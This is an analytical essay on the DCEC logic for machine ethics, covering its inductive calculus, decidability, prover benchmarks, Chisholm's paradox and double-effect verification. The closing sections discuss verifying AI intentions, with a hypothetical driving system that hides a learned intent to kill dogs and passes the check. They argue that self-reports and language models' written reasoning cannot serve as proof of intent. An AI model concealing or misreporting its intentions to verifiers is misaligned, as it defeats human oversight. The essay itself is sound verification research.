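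Bringsjord and colleagues also answer an objection from the theory of voting. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy a few reasonable conditions unless one individual is a dictator. Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved similar results for combining judgements. One of their replies, that the adjudicator is a benevolent dictator, misses the point because Arrow's dictator is one of the voters and the adjudicator isn't. Their better reply is that the devices supply arguments as well as verdicts, so the adjudicator has more information than the theorems allow for. That could work, but in the building case the strengths depend only on the number of devices on each side.

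### The inductive calculus

*Reasoning with cognitive likelihood for artificially-intelligent agents* (Giancola, 2023) introduces a calculus for uncertainty without numbers, using a case like the following. Suppose you are waiting at a red light. It turns green, but a car from the left is speeding up towards a light that has just turned red. You can tell that the driver will probably go through it, but you couldn't put a number on the chance.

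The calculus is IDCEC, the inductive relative of DCEC. In an inductive logic, premises can support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* lists its 11 likelihood values. They run from 5 (certain) through 4 (evident), 3 (overwhelmingly likely, or beyond reasonable doubt), 2 (likely) and 1 (more likely than not) to 0 (counterbalanced). The values from −1 to −5 are the corresponding degrees of unlikelihood, ending with "certainly not". The article prints four of the schemata:

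- **Testimony**: if somebody tells agent a that φ, then afterwards a believes φ with strength 1.
- **Perception**: if a perceives that φ, then a believes φ with strength 4.
- **Persistence**: if a believes φ with some strength, a later believes it with the same strength, unless there is a proof that a no longer does.
- **Weakest link**: if φ is provable from beliefs that are consistent with one another, a believes φ with the strength of the weakest of them. This applies only to strengths from 0 to 5.

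Under DCEC's rule for testimony, the hearer learns only that the speaker believes what they said. Here the hearer also acquires a weak belief in the statement itself. Persistence lets agents change their minds, which R_B does not, but only when there is a proof that the agent has given up the belief. None of the four schemata yields that conclusion, so the proof has to come from elsewhere in the model.

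An agent is now less than certain of what it perceives, because it may be seeing an illusion. But the article keeps all of DCEC's schemata when it adds these, and R1 and R4 together imply that whatever an agent perceives is true. The modeller has to drop R1 to allow mistaken perception.

The requirement of consistent premises replaces the limit of 2. In the three-ticket lottery, "every ticket will lose" can no longer combine with "some ticket will win" to prove any statement. But "ticket 1 will lose", "ticket 2 will lose" and "one of the three will win" are consistent with one another. If the agent believes the first two with strength 1, the weakest-link rule makes it believe with strength 1 that ticket 3 will win. It can conclude the same about tickets 1 and 2, so for each ticket, the agent believes that the ticket will win and also believes that it will lose.

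The article also says that an agent need not be certain of every theorem of elementary logic, since there are infinitely many and people have never come across most of them. But the weakest-link rule implies that an agent certain of anything is certain of every such theorem, because a theorem can be proved from any premise.

### When arguments compete

ShadowAdjudicator (2020), which is built on ShadowProver, searches for arguments in the inductive calculus. When two arguments have incompatible conclusions, the stronger one defeats the weaker. New information can strengthen or weaken either argument, so which one prevails may change.

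The Monty Hall problem shows how this works. A prize is behind one of three doors, and the contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens door 3 to reveal a donkey and offers a switch to door 2. Switching wins whenever the first choice was wrong, so it wins 2/3 of the time. Many people think the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the prize, so they see no reason to switch.

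The article assigns strength 4 to the argument for switching because it relies on what the contestant perceives. The argument for staying gets at most strength 1 because its claim of equal chances rests only on many people saying so. The first argument therefore defeats the second.

But the contestant knows how the game works only because the host explains it, and beliefs based on testimony have strength 1. By the weakest-link rule, the argument for switching then also has strength 1, so the two arguments tie. The argument for staying fails because it leaves out the host's knowledge of where the prize is, and comparing strengths doesn't detect this mistake.

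The article also tells a new version of the building story, in which the devices move around a simulated grid and the adjudicator judges whether the people inside are a threat. This time the high-altitude drone reports only that it sees a building, and the strength of "there is a threat" is 0. The strength stays at 0 when dust blocks the low-altitude drone's camera, rises to 1 when the radar detects two men around a device, and falls to −2, "unlikely", when the dust clears and the camera shows a car engine. Each run of the program took less than 3 seconds on a laptop.

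This improves on the count because a drone that sees nobody is no longer counted. The camera's report defeats the radar's because rules written for this scenario rank the camera above the radar. ShadowAdjudicator applies the ranking correctly, but the modeller made the important decision in advance by choosing that ranking.

In another test, the lab's robot PERI.2 solved a puzzle of placing coloured pieces on a grid. It saw that the blue square had to go in one of four places, three of which were taken, so it put the piece in the fourth. When the researchers hid some clues with a fog machine, PERI.2 found no proof and did not complete the puzzle. Stopping without a proof is the right response in a puzzle, but a robot in a smoke-filled ward may have to act on its best guess.

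In 2020, Giancola, Bringsjord and colleagues proposed adjudication for self-driving cars, after a car with serious design errors failed to recognize a pedestrian and killed her. Several AI agents would argue for different actions, and an adjudicator would choose among them. Adjudication could help only if at least one agent argued for braking.

### Words or numbers?

The researchers prefer words to probabilities because people rarely use probabilities and often misuse them. A robot could tell a nurse that an infection is likely and name the supporting symptoms, and the nurse could point out that one symptom has another cause. Words also work for beliefs about other people's beliefs, where probabilities are hard to obtain. But a program can calculate with probabilities and still report the result in words, so people's trouble with numbers only justifies hiding them from users.

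Without numerical probabilities, it is hard to check whether a robot is too confident. If a forecaster gives many events an 80% chance, about 80% of them should happen. "Likely" isn't tied to a frequency, so no one can tell from the robot's record whether it uses the word correctly, and the robot can't learn from that record either. The perception schema gives every sighting strength 4, even if the camera is often wrong at night.

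The calculus also gives too little weight to agreement between witnesses. Suppose the prior probability of a threat is 50%, and two independent sensors, each right 80% of the time, both report one. The probability of a threat is then 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. In the calculus, each report produces a belief of strength 1, and none of the published schemata strengthens the belief because the reports agree.

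Many decisions also need finer distinctions than 11 values allow. If evacuating a ward would kill one person on average and a fire would kill 20, evacuation is worthwhile when the chance of fire is above 5%. "Unlikely" could describe a chance of 1% or 20%, which call for opposite decisions.

Some dialects of IDCEC include probabilities, and other researchers also combine logic with probability. In *Epistemic Logic of Likelihood and Belief*, an agent can believe something whose probability is below 1, and it then also believes anything it considers more likely. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025) model moral choices as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions with uncertain outcomes. They test their algorithm on whether to steal insulin for somebody who needs it. According to *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (2025), joining ethical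 theories with learning systems in a single architecture is an open challenge.

Two Rensselaer theses extend the lab's approach. One of them, *Towards automated planning and goal recognition under qualitative uncertainty*, applies Chisholm's ideas and likelihood values to planning and to inferring another agent's goal. It grades the likelihood of individual facts because people often weigh evidence one fact at a time, whereas earlier methods compare the likelihood of whole situations.

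*Hybrid cognitive robotics+ & explorations therein with the robot peri.2* combines logic with other kinds of processing because logic alone can't handle tasks such as reliable image recognition. An image recognizer typically gives each detected object a numerical score. If the logic turns every detection into a belief of strength 4, it discards that score, and the robot is as confident about a shape in smoke as about a patient in plain view.

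## Is the logic too expressive to compute with?

Even without graded beliefs, no program can decide every question in DCEC. The difficulty starts with the first-order logic it contains. Suppose a program could determine, for any premises and any goal, whether DCEC proves the goal. The modal schemata make no difference when the premises and goal have no modal operators, because erasing the operators from a DCEC proof leaves an ordinary first-order proof. The program would therefore decide first-order provability, which Church and Turing proved impossible.

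DCEC is still semi-decidable, so a program can eventually find any proof that exists but may search forever when there is none.

### What the rest of the language adds

Some fragments of first-order logic are decidable, such as the formulas with only two variables or those with only one-place predicates like Ill(x). But according to *Undecidability of first-order modal and intuitionistic logics with two variables* (2017), most logics that add modal operators to first-order logic are undecidable even with two variables and a single one-place predicate.

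First-order modal logic is undecidable even with only one-place predicates because, as Padmanabha, Ramanujam and Wang (2018) explain in *Bundled fragments of first-order modal logic*, a modal operator works like an extra quantifier. The formula "the nurse considers it possible that x is on duty and y is ill" has only one-place predicates, but it can represent any relation between two people, such as "x supervises y". Suppose the nurse considers possible just one situation for each person d, in which only d is on duty and exactly the people d supervises are ill. The formula is then true of x and y exactly when x supervises y, and first-order logic with one two-place relation is undecidable.

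This theorem is about logics with possible worlds, so it doesn't automatically apply to DCEC. But DCEC's agents also believe everything that follows from their beliefs, so simplifying the first-order part but not the operators probably wouldn't make DCEC decidable.

Rejecting possible worlds makes common knowledge easier to compute with. In possible-worlds semantics, common knowledge amounts to infinitely many statements, one for each depth of nesting. *A First-Order Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability* (2019) points out that no program can list all the valid formulas of first-order logic with this operator, so no program can confirm every valid formula. DCEC's rule R3 derives only finite chains of knowledge from common knowledge, and no schema in the 2017 list leads from those chains back to common knowledge. Proofs therefore stay finite, but some statements that are true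 on the usual reading have no proof.

Quantifiers over formulas could make the logic much harder to compute with. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would like to ask whether an agent satisfies the doctrine of double effect in *every* situation, which needs such a quantifier. *Satisfiability of Arbitrary Public Announcement Logic with Common Knowledge is Σ¹₁-hard* (2023) concerns a logic that has common knowledge and quantifies over announcements, but has no first-order quantifiers. The hardness result implies that no program can list that logic's valid formulas.

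Arithmetic also causes difficulty. Whole-number arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is decidable, as Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1930. But according to *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), programmers who implemented the procedure from the 1950s onwards found that it couldn't handle even very simple formulas. With multiplication included, no program can list exactly the true statements. The trolley examples avoid these difficulties because F2 only adds a few known numbers and compares the total with 0.5.

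The event calculus's defaults are more troublesome. In ordinary logic, a new premise never invalidates a proof. In the trolley model, one can prove that the trolley is at position 23 at moment 23 if nobody acts, but this no longer follows if somebody throws the switch at moment 3. The conclusion therefore depends on the absence of other events, which a program can't always confirm.

A modeller can avoid this by stating the assumption as a premise. For the lamp that someone switches on at time 1 and off at time 6, the premise is

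∀a ∀t [Happens(a, t) ↔ (a = switchOn ∧ t = 1) ∨ (a = switchOff ∧ t = 6)]

This is an ordinary formula, so the defaults no longer cause trouble. But the modeller has to list the events in advance, and a DCEC prover can derive new ones because R13 turns intentions into acts. If a robot intends an act that the list leaves out, the list and R13 contradict each other.

### Passing because no proof exists

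Under the 2006 rule, a robot may act only if it can prove that the action is permissible. In the double-effect test, by contrast, clause F1 holds if there is *no* proof that the agent ought to refrain, and clause F3b holds if there is *no* proof that the agent intends harm.

If a program finds a proof that an action is forbidden, F1 fails. If it runs out of possible proofs without finding one, F1 holds. If it runs out of time first, F1 remains undecided, because a longer search might have found a proof. The logic is semi-decidable, so there is a general way to confirm that an action is forbidden but none to confirm that it isn't. A cautious robot would treat a timeout as a failure of F1. ShadowProver verified F1 and F3b for the trolley cases in well under a second, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord don't say whether it had exhausted the search.

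F3b also multiplies the work by requiring a separate absence of proof for every harmful effect at every moment up to the horizon. They suggest a careful formalization would remain tractable if the horizon were infinite. A single general proof can sometimes cover infinitely many moments, but with an infinite horizon F3b would require infinitely many absences of proof.

F4 also depends on a failed proof, since a harm counts as a side effect if the prover finds no proof that the good would be lost without the victim. A safer alternative is to prove that the good would still come about without the victim. In the switch case, P1 and P2 provably survive without P3.

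Even a search that ends properly can give the wrong result. Suppose a ward robot r is about to give penicillin to Ann, who has an infection. Its model Γ contains two relevant premises, where σ describes the situation:

1. ∀x [Allergic(x) → O(r, 1, σ, ¬happens(action(r, givePenicillin(x)), 1))]
2. Allergic(ann)

The prohibition follows immediately, so F1 fails and the robot withholds the penicillin. Now suppose that nobody has entered Ann's allergy in the chart, so line 2 is missing. The prohibition can no longer be proved, and a perfect prover would correctly report this, so F1 holds. The robot can prove that penicillin will cure the infection and that it intends the cure, so F2 and F3a hold. The model doesn't include an allergic reaction, so F3b and F4 have no harm to apply to, and the robot gives Ann the penicillin.

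The same thing happens if the chart records an allergy for "the patient in bed 4" and the robot doesn't know that patient is Ann. Under the 2006 rule, a missing premise would instead make the robot stop and ask, because it would have to prove that giving Ann penicillin is permissible, and for that it would need to know that she isn't allergic.

F1 could demand a proof of permission too:

Γ ⊢ ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t))

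This is the condition printed in the preprint with "not provable" changed to "provable". Deontic logicians call an explicit permission strong and the absence of a prohibition weak. Strong permission is safer but takes more work, because engineers would have to write down everything that a robot may do. The trolley model contains no permissions, and DCEC has no schema for deriving them, so both throwing the switch and pushing P3 would fail the condition.

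Govindarajulu and Bringsjord already have most of a remedy for intentions. They imagine two self-driving systems that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so, so only the other complies with the doctrine. If Γ leaves out the cruel intention, both pass F3b. They therefore require a "gray box", a system whose intentions a verifier can assert as formulas, including that it lacks a given intention. F3b could then require a proof that the agent does *not* intend the harm. They add that a system that reports its own intentions in words would not be enough, because the verifier would have to trust its honesty.

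### The defence of a rich language

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that they will "eventually run into efficiency issues" but are cautiously optimistic, because people who verify software and formalize physics routinely deal with undecidable logics. They cite the use of a first-order prover to check that two computer memories behave alike. This is a good answer for engineers checking a robot's policy in advance, who can rewrite the policy or add a lemma if the prover fails, and wait for a proof before deploying it. The answer is weaker for a robot that must decide within seconds. It doesn't help with F1 at all, because a failed search there counts in favour of the action.

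Another proposal is a library of common proof patterns, written in a language in which a proof is a kind of program. If most cases on a ward follow the pattern of the alarm proof, a prover can try that pattern before starting an unguided search. This should help it find existing proofs faster, but it can't show that no proof exists.

Another option is to restrict the language. Govindarajulu and colleagues plan to isolate fragments of DCEC, and some dialects limit the nesting of operators. But the small calculus of belief, obligation and goals that the group published in 2019 and any dialect that limits only nesting are still undecidable, because they contain all of first-order logic.

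Their main argument is that ethics needs this expressive power, because comparing actions and ranking them by their consequences requires quantifiers. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord make a similar point about utilities, and say that models that treat sentences as wholes, without quantifiers, are not expressive enough for double effect. They also object that purely extensional systems fall into contradictions like the one about Moe and the knife.

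The objection about the knife is a reason to use modal operators, but not quantifiers. Propositional modal logic, which has operators but no quantifiers, also blocks the unwanted swap, and its standard versions are decidable. The robot doesn't need quantifiers to compare a short list of actions either, because it can compute the utility of each one and choose the action with the highest utility.

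Quantifiers are most useful when the robot doesn't know which objects there are. "Somebody in this ward is allergic to penicillin" and "the nurse knows who is allergic" both differ from any list of named patients. Padmanabha and colleagues found a decidable fragment that handles statements like the second by requiring every quantifier to be attached to a modal operator. But this fragment has no names, functions or equality, so it can't state that Moe is the owner of the knife. It also can't express the event calculus's axioms, because their quantifiers aren't attached to operators.

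The monodic fragment allows at most one free variable inside an operator. "There is a patient whom the robot knows to be ill" qualifies, but "there are a nurse and a patient such that the robot knows the nurse is treating the patient" doesn't. The 2008 axiom about Sally's persisting beliefs isn't monodic either, since both the fluent and the moment are free inside its belief operator. Combining the monodic restriction with a decidable part of first-order logic often gives a decidable modal logic, but *Fusions of One-Variable First-Order Modal Logics* (2026) shows that the result is undecidable for two-variable logic with counting over one class of models. Practical goals can require counting, such as "No three blocks on the table should be of the same color" in *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems*.

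### What the published examples need

Most of the lab's examples involve a few named agents and a short stretch of time. In these cases, one can replace "for all" with a long "and", and "there is" with a long "or". In the trolley model, the agent's duty to see that P1 never dies then becomes a duty to see that P1 does not die at any of the ten moments up to the horizon.

| Example | What it needs beyond propositional logic |
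|---|---|
| Trolley cases | Obligation, belief and intention |
| False-belief tasks at a fixed level | Nested beliefs |
| False-belief tasks at every level | Nested beliefs and a way to generalize over levels |
| Meeting room with three blocks | Nested beliefs |
| "Expectation of usefulness" in any room | Nested beliefs and quantifiers |
| Naos and the pills | Knowledge and a symbol for "I" |
| The vengeful Nao | Obligation, belief, desire and intention |
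| The honest seller | Belief and a rule with a variable, so that it applies to new items |

So the examples that need quantifiers are those that state or learn a general law. Even there, a modeller could write the law with quantifiers and let a program replace it with all its instances before reasoning. Answer set programming, which Berreby and colleagues used for double effect, works this way. The drawback is the number of instances. The central axiom of the event calculus mentions a fluent, an event and two moments, so a ward with 50 fluents, 30 kinds of event and 100 moments gives about 7.4 million instances of that axiom, even if we count only pairs of moments in the right order. A first-order prover needs only the axiom and can create instances as required.

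Reasoning about nested beliefs also takes a lot of computation, even in decidable systems. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) describes agents that plan by simulating one another. An agent with four models of other agents at each of four levels must solve 256 hard planning problems. But deep nesting may rarely be necessary. In one analysis of many games, people reasoned an average of about 1.5 levels deep, though other researchers have found settings in which people reason as deeply as they can.

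Researchers who prefer weaker logics accept a less expressive language in return for a definite answer. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023) describes how the undecidability of first-order logic led the field to restricted languages, and notes that reasoning is often hard even in the decidable ones. Lindner and colleagues check plans against several moral principles, including double effect, in work that *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) extends. Their method evaluates formulas directly on a plan, so "not forbidden" is either true or false of that plan. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) computes both kinds of permission in an efficient logic whose rules allow exceptions.

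These methods prevent timeouts but don't supply missing premises. If the model of the ward omits Ann's allergy, a prover for a decidable logic will quickly give the definite answer that nothing forbids the penicillin. A weaker modal logic would be enough for the trolley cases and most of the lab's other examples, and its prover would always give an answer. DCEC is easier to justify for general laws and for agents or objects that the modeller can't list.

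### Speed, and what to compare it with

The lab's published times range from about a tenth of a millisecond for a first-order inference to just over two minutes for one of the absurd counterfactuals. The lab designed all these problems itself, and the models are small.

Govindarajulu and colleagues wrote in 2019 that direct comparison with other modal provers was not possible because no similar reasoning systems existed for DCEC. This is true of the whole calculus, but a comparison was possible for part of it. For a single agent at a single moment, R_K and R4 make K behave like the operator of a standard modal logic called M, in which whatever is known is true. A benchmark for M already existed in 2019.

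Steen, Sutcliffe and Benzmüller (2025) used it in *Solving Quantified Modal Logic Problems by Translation to Classical Logics*. The QMLTP library contains 600 problems in first-order modal logic, 580 with one operator and 20 with several. The researchers posed each of the 580 in 15 versions, one for each combination of five logics and three assumptions about which objects exist in which worlds. The other 20 brought the total to 8,720, and each program had 60 seconds per problem.

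MleanCoP and nanoCoP-M reason directly with modal operators. For the other programs, software first translated each problem into a first-order or higher-order logic statement about possible worlds. This table gives selected results for the 6,960 one-operator problems in the four logics that MleanCoP and nanoCoP-M support. "Refuted" means the program showed that the conclusion doesn't follow.

| Program | Method | Proved | Refuted |
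|---|---|---|---|
| MleanCoP | Direct | 3,338 | 1,533 |
| nanoCoP-M | Direct | 2,892 | 1,606 |
| Vampire | First-order translation | 3,345 | 1,890 |
| Leo-III | Higher-order translation | 3,262 | 0 |
| Nitpick | Higher-order translation | 0 | 2,385 |

Together, the programs settled 6,161 of these problems, about 89%. So undecidability often isn't an obstacle in practice for problems of this kind.

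F1 and F3b need refutations like these. Nitpick searches for countermodels, which show that no proof exists. No program can find a countermodel in every such case, but Nitpick found one in more than 2,000 cases. A similar tool for DCEC could confirm many cases of "not forbidden", but someone would first have to define models in which DCEC's schemata hold.

In the same evaluation, MleanCoP and nanoCoP-M gave opposite answers to 11 problems. Checks against the other programs suggested that nanoCoP-M was wrong, and Steen and colleagues removed those 11 results. A similar comparison would be valuable for ShadowProver, whose algorithm has no published proof of soundness.

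ShadowProver could first be tested on the library's problems in M. The closest match to DCEC is the version in which an object that exists in one world also exists in every world linked to it, because R_K lets an agent that knows a general law know each instance. Of the 580 problems in that version, MleanCoP proved 246 and Vampire 239, while Nitpick refuted 202. But these problems would test only a small part of DCEC, since 80 of them contain no modal operator and almost none has more than one.

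A benchmark for the full calculus would need several things that don't yet exist:

- One fixed set of rules, with the misprints in R10 and R13 corrected.
- Problems with known answers, including many that have no proof. For those, somebody has to supply a model or another argument that no proof exists.
- Families of problems that grow, such as trolley cases with 2, 20 and 200 people, or false-belief tasks with deeper nesting.
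- A shared notation. The TPTP languages, which Steen and colleagues used, can already express "Alice knows that pigs don't fly" and common knowledge between Alice and Bob. DCEC would also need a moment for each operator and quantifiers over agents.
- A rival program running on the same computer with the same time limit.

The benchmark's comparison prover could be an ordinary first-order prover working from an encoding of DCEC's whole proof system. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord rejected that method as too slow but published no times for it, so the benchmark would also measure how much faster shadowing is.

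## Is the calculus a sound basis for machine ethics?

Even a fast and correct prover would guide a robot poorly if the calculus led to wrong conclusions about duty. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord claim that their dyadic operator "blocks the standard list" of contradictions in standard deontic logic, but they don't work through any of them, so the claim needs testing on the best-known one.

### Jones and his neighbours

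Roderick Chisholm's story of 1963 has four sentences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* gives in roughly this form:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones doesn't go.

The story seems consistent, and none of its sentences seems to follow from the others. In standard deontic logic, with g for going and t for telling, the sentences become ○g, ○(g → t), ¬g → ○¬t and ¬g. The first two give ○t and the last two give ○¬t, which the logic doesn't allow together. Rewriting the second or third sentence can remove the contradiction, but then the rewritten sentence follows from another. If the third becomes ○(¬g → ¬t), it follows from the first, and if the second becomes g → ○t, it follows from the fourth. The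 Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes many systems in which the sentences either contradict one another or lose their independence.

For the DCEC version, suppose that Jones (j) thinks the matter over at moment 1, can telephone at moment 2 and can arrive at moment 3. Let σ mean that the neighbours need help, Go that Jones arrives at moment 3, and Tell that he telephones at moment 2. The four sentences become:

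1. O(j, 1, σ, Go)
2. O(j, 1, Go, Tell)
3. O(j, 1, ¬Go, ¬Tell)
4. ¬Go

No contradiction follows, and the four formulas are independent. R14 is the only schema in the 2017 list that mentions O, and it turns a recognized duty into an intention. It applies only to an agent with beliefs, and none of these formulas states a belief of Jones's. The claim holds for the operator on its own, but mainly because the operator has so few rules. The calculus can't derive that Jones, who isn't going, ought not to telephone.

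The trouble returns when Jones is aware of his situation. Suppose he believes that his neighbours need help, that he won't go, and that he has all three duties. The proof continues:

5. K(j, 1, I(j, 1, Go)). From the first duty, by R14.
6. K(j, 1, Go). From line 5, by R_K and the corrected R13, which makes every intention succeed.
7. I(j, 1, Tell). From line 6 and the second duty, by R14.
8. I(j, 1, ¬Tell). From the third duty and Jones's belief that he won't go, by R14.
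9. Go. From line 6, by R4. This contradicts line 4.

In standard deontic logic, Jones has a duty to telephone and a duty not to. DCEC instead derives an intention to telephone and an intention not to, and then a contradiction. Removing R13 eliminates lines 6, 7 and 9, but Jones still intends to go and not to telephone, which the second sentence forbids.

The calculus can handle a breach that the agent didn't know it was committing. Suppose a ward robot has a duty to report any missed dose, and it misses a two o'clock dose because nobody told it about the prescription. When it learns of the omission, R14 gives it an intention to report. But the calculus can't consistently represent a case where the robot knowingly skips the dose to deal with a cardiac arrest. The robot recognized its duty to give the dose, so R14 and R13 imply that it gave the dose, which contradicts the fact that it didn't.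 Rules about what to do after a breach matter most in cases like this one.

DCEC\* has another problem if R15, the rule in Bringsjord and Giancola for swapping equivalent conditions, treats any two true conditions as equivalent. Since σ and ¬Go are both true, R15 would then turn the first duty into a duty to go on condition that Jones doesn't go.

Other logics deal with the story by adding structure that DCEC lacks. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) describes two of them. One ranks possible situations from best to worst, so that the third sentence means roughly that Jones doesn't telephone in the best situations in which he stays at home. The other, by Carmo and Jones, separates what ideally ought to happen from what ought to happen now that somebody has broken a duty. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) instead requires derived duties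 to be consistent with the facts. A similar restriction on R14 would stop Jones from intending what he believes he won't do, but it would also excuse a robot from trying whenever it expected to fail.

None of these is an agreed solution. Won, in *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited*, argues that the orthodox approach, which ranks situations, still misrepresents ordinary reasoning about broken duties. According to *Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts* (2014), no definitive solution has emerged since 1963 because the story raises several separate problems. So the calculus is not unusual in lacking an agreed solution, but its designers can't claim the paradox as a point in its favour.

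### Permission and conflict

DCEC has no operator for permission, and although it can express permission as ¬O(a, t, φ, ¬χ), no schema derives that formula from a duty. Standard deontic logic has an axiom that allows this inference. In Farjami and colleagues' example, someone who is obliged to submit an assignment is also permitted to submit it. Under the 2006 rule, a robot using DCEC could therefore have a duty to restart a ventilator but be unable to prove that it is permitted to do so.

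Adding a schema that derives ¬O(a, t, φ, ¬χ) from O(a, t, φ, χ) is the obvious repair, but it would make two conflicting duties under the same condition contradict each other, so the calculus could no longer describe a genuine dilemma. Standard deontic logic has this problem. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) explains that two contradictory obligations in that logic make everything obligatory. DCEC's operator tolerates such a pair, which is an advantage until R14 turns both duties into intentions.

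When duties conflict, some rule has to settle which one gives way. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) represents norms as constraints that others can preempt, and handles Chisholm's paradox this way. DCEC has no such mechanism. In their 2021 paper on adjudication, Bringsjord and colleagues set dilemmas aside, though they hold that a logic-based agent can resolve one only if it can weigh incompatible arguments.

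### Who supplies the ethics?

In the trolley simulations, the agent doesn't work out its moral premises. The modeller hands them over:

- **The duty.** A formula states that the agent ought to save P1 and P2. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would prefer the agent to derive this from simpler premises, but they point out that experimenters also tell human participants to save these people.
- **The utilities.** The two researchers assume a ready-made utility function. They say that the obvious way to get one is to learn it, but cite arguments that this can be very hard.
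- **The prohibitions.** They assume a ranking of actions as forbidden, neutral or obligatory. The trolley model contains no prohibition at all.

The verdict depends on these choices. In the switch case, the net utility was 13 − 5. If the modeller counts P3's death as w instead of 1, it becomes 13 − 5w, and the action fails F2 once w reaches 2.5, because the total no longer exceeds 0.5. A modeller who counts a child's death three times as much as an adult's will get a different answer from the same prover, and nothing in the calculus shows whether that weighting is right.

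Critics can therefore object that the calculus takes as given the hard part of ethics, which is deciding what is forbidden and how much each outcome matters. Moral philosophers and ordinary people disagree about these questions, whereas deriving what follows from the answers is comparatively easy.

Bringsjord and colleagues divide the work of building an ethical robot into four steps. People first select one or more ethical theories from families such as utilitarianism, virtue ethics and divine command. Engineers then automate proofs about which actions the theory allows, build this reasoning into the robot's operating system, and install the result in a physical robot that they can formally verify. If people choose utilitarianism, for instance, a formula defines an action as obligatory if and only if it maximizes happiness among the available options.

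This is a reasonable approach. Engineers who verify software also start from a specification that someone else wrote, and proving that the software meets it is valuable even when people dispute the specification. The approach also leaves the moral choice with people who can be held responsible for it.

But choosing a doctrine and formalizing it don't separate as cleanly as the answer requires. A hospital board that selects the doctrine of double effect hasn't yet decided how to count moments of death or what makes a harm a means. The formulas determine the answers to those questions, and some of the answers are morally wrong, as when the deletion test rules out morphine. The board would have to review the formulas as well as the doctrine, and few boards can read them.

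The four steps are also unfinished. For the old hospital building, Bringsjord and colleagues report completing only the first step. They had put part of the reasoning into ShadowProver but had not integrated it into a robot's operating system. They say that finishing the third step needs no new research.

They also respond to the objection that people must write the machine's knowledge by hand. They plan to connect their reasoners to existing databases of structured knowledge, and they suggest that reasoning over new perceptions can produce new knowledge. Both methods help the machine acquire facts, such as who is in a building, but they don't help much with duties, because no DCEC schema derives a duty from facts alone.

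They also consider the objection that a machine whose operating system fixes its ethics is an "ethical zombie" and not a moral agent. They are willing to accept the label if necessary. They model such a machine on the reasoning of accomplished mathematicians, which is more precise than everyday moral thinking. Mathematicians are a good model for drawing conclusions from axioms, but a less obvious one for choosing the axioms, which is where most moral disagreement lies.

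### Reading a machine's intentions

Even if people agree on a code and write it down correctly, someone still has to check the machines that don't reason in DCEC, which is most of them. Checking them against the doctrine of double effect requires finding out what they intend.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord place machines on a spectrum. A white box is a system whose beliefs and intentions an engineer can read at any moment. A black box takes in perceptions and produces actions, and nobody can see what happens in between. Their "gray box" requirement is the minimum for verification. At any time, a verifier must be able to assert two kinds of formula about the system a, if they are true:

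- I(a, t, φ) or ¬I(a, t, φ): the system intends φ, or doesn't.
- ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬φ): φ is not forbidden to the system.

The two researchers explain why a utility function isn't enough to determine what an agent intends. Winning a million dollars has high utility for most people, but rational people don't intend to win it because they know it is out of reach. An intention depends at least on utility and the perceived chance of success. They call the step from motivation to intention an open question.

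If the verifier takes the prohibitions from the machine, a machine that recognizes none will pass F1 whatever it does. The prohibitions have to come from the ethical code that people chose, so the machine needs to reveal only its intentions.

The 2017 paper sketches how two common kinds of system could meet the requirement. The first is a planner in the style of STRIPS, a classic program that represents each action by its preconditions, the facts it adds to the current state and the facts it deletes from it. The planner is given an explicit goal, so its intention is known. For F4, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord define e1 as a means to e2 if e1 is a precondition of some action in the plan and a later action adds e2.

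For example, suppose a robot has to free patients from a locked ward. It stuns the guard, takes the key, and opens the door. The guard's unconsciousness is a precondition of taking the key, and the later action of opening the door adds "the patients are free". The harm therefore counts as a means, which is the right result.

Now suppose there is no key, and the robot can open the door as soon as the guard is unconscious. The harm is then a precondition of the action that frees the patients, and no later action adds their freedom. The definition requires a later action, so it doesn't count the harm as a means, even though the connection is now more direct. The definition also wrongly counts some harms as means. If the robot takes the key and then fills a water jug, the guard's unconsciousness counts as a means to the full jug. Tracing preconditions back from the good effect and checking whether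 the harm is among them would correct both errors.

The second sketch concerns partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which an agent that can't see the whole state of the world chooses actions to maximize its expected reward. Double effect is hard to apply to these models because the agent's only goal is reward, and because each state is an indivisible unit, so one can't pick out the good and bad effects within it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest describing each state by a set of variables, such as "dog alive: yes", and adding up the utilities of their values. They also suggest giving the agent one or more goal states, from which a verifier could read its intentions.

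Goal states record what the designer asked for, which may not be what the trained system pursues. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's example, a self-driving system has learned to like killing dogs. If its designer lists "arrive at the destination" as the goal, the verifier will record only that intention, and the system will pass F3b. The sketch also does not define a means for POMDPs, so F4 cannot be applied. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord present both sketches as preliminary.

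They consider black-box systems "impossible to verify" and don't accept a system's own report of its intentions as a substitute for verification.

### What this means for language models

The concession covers today's language models. Developers can inspect every number in a model, but they can't read a formula such as ¬I(a, t, φ) from those numbers, so for the purposes of the requirement the model is close to a black box. The reasoning a model writes out before answering doesn't change this, because that text is also an output. It may be a good guide to what the model will do, but a verifier who uses it as a premise about the model's intentions is assuming what the verification was meant to check.

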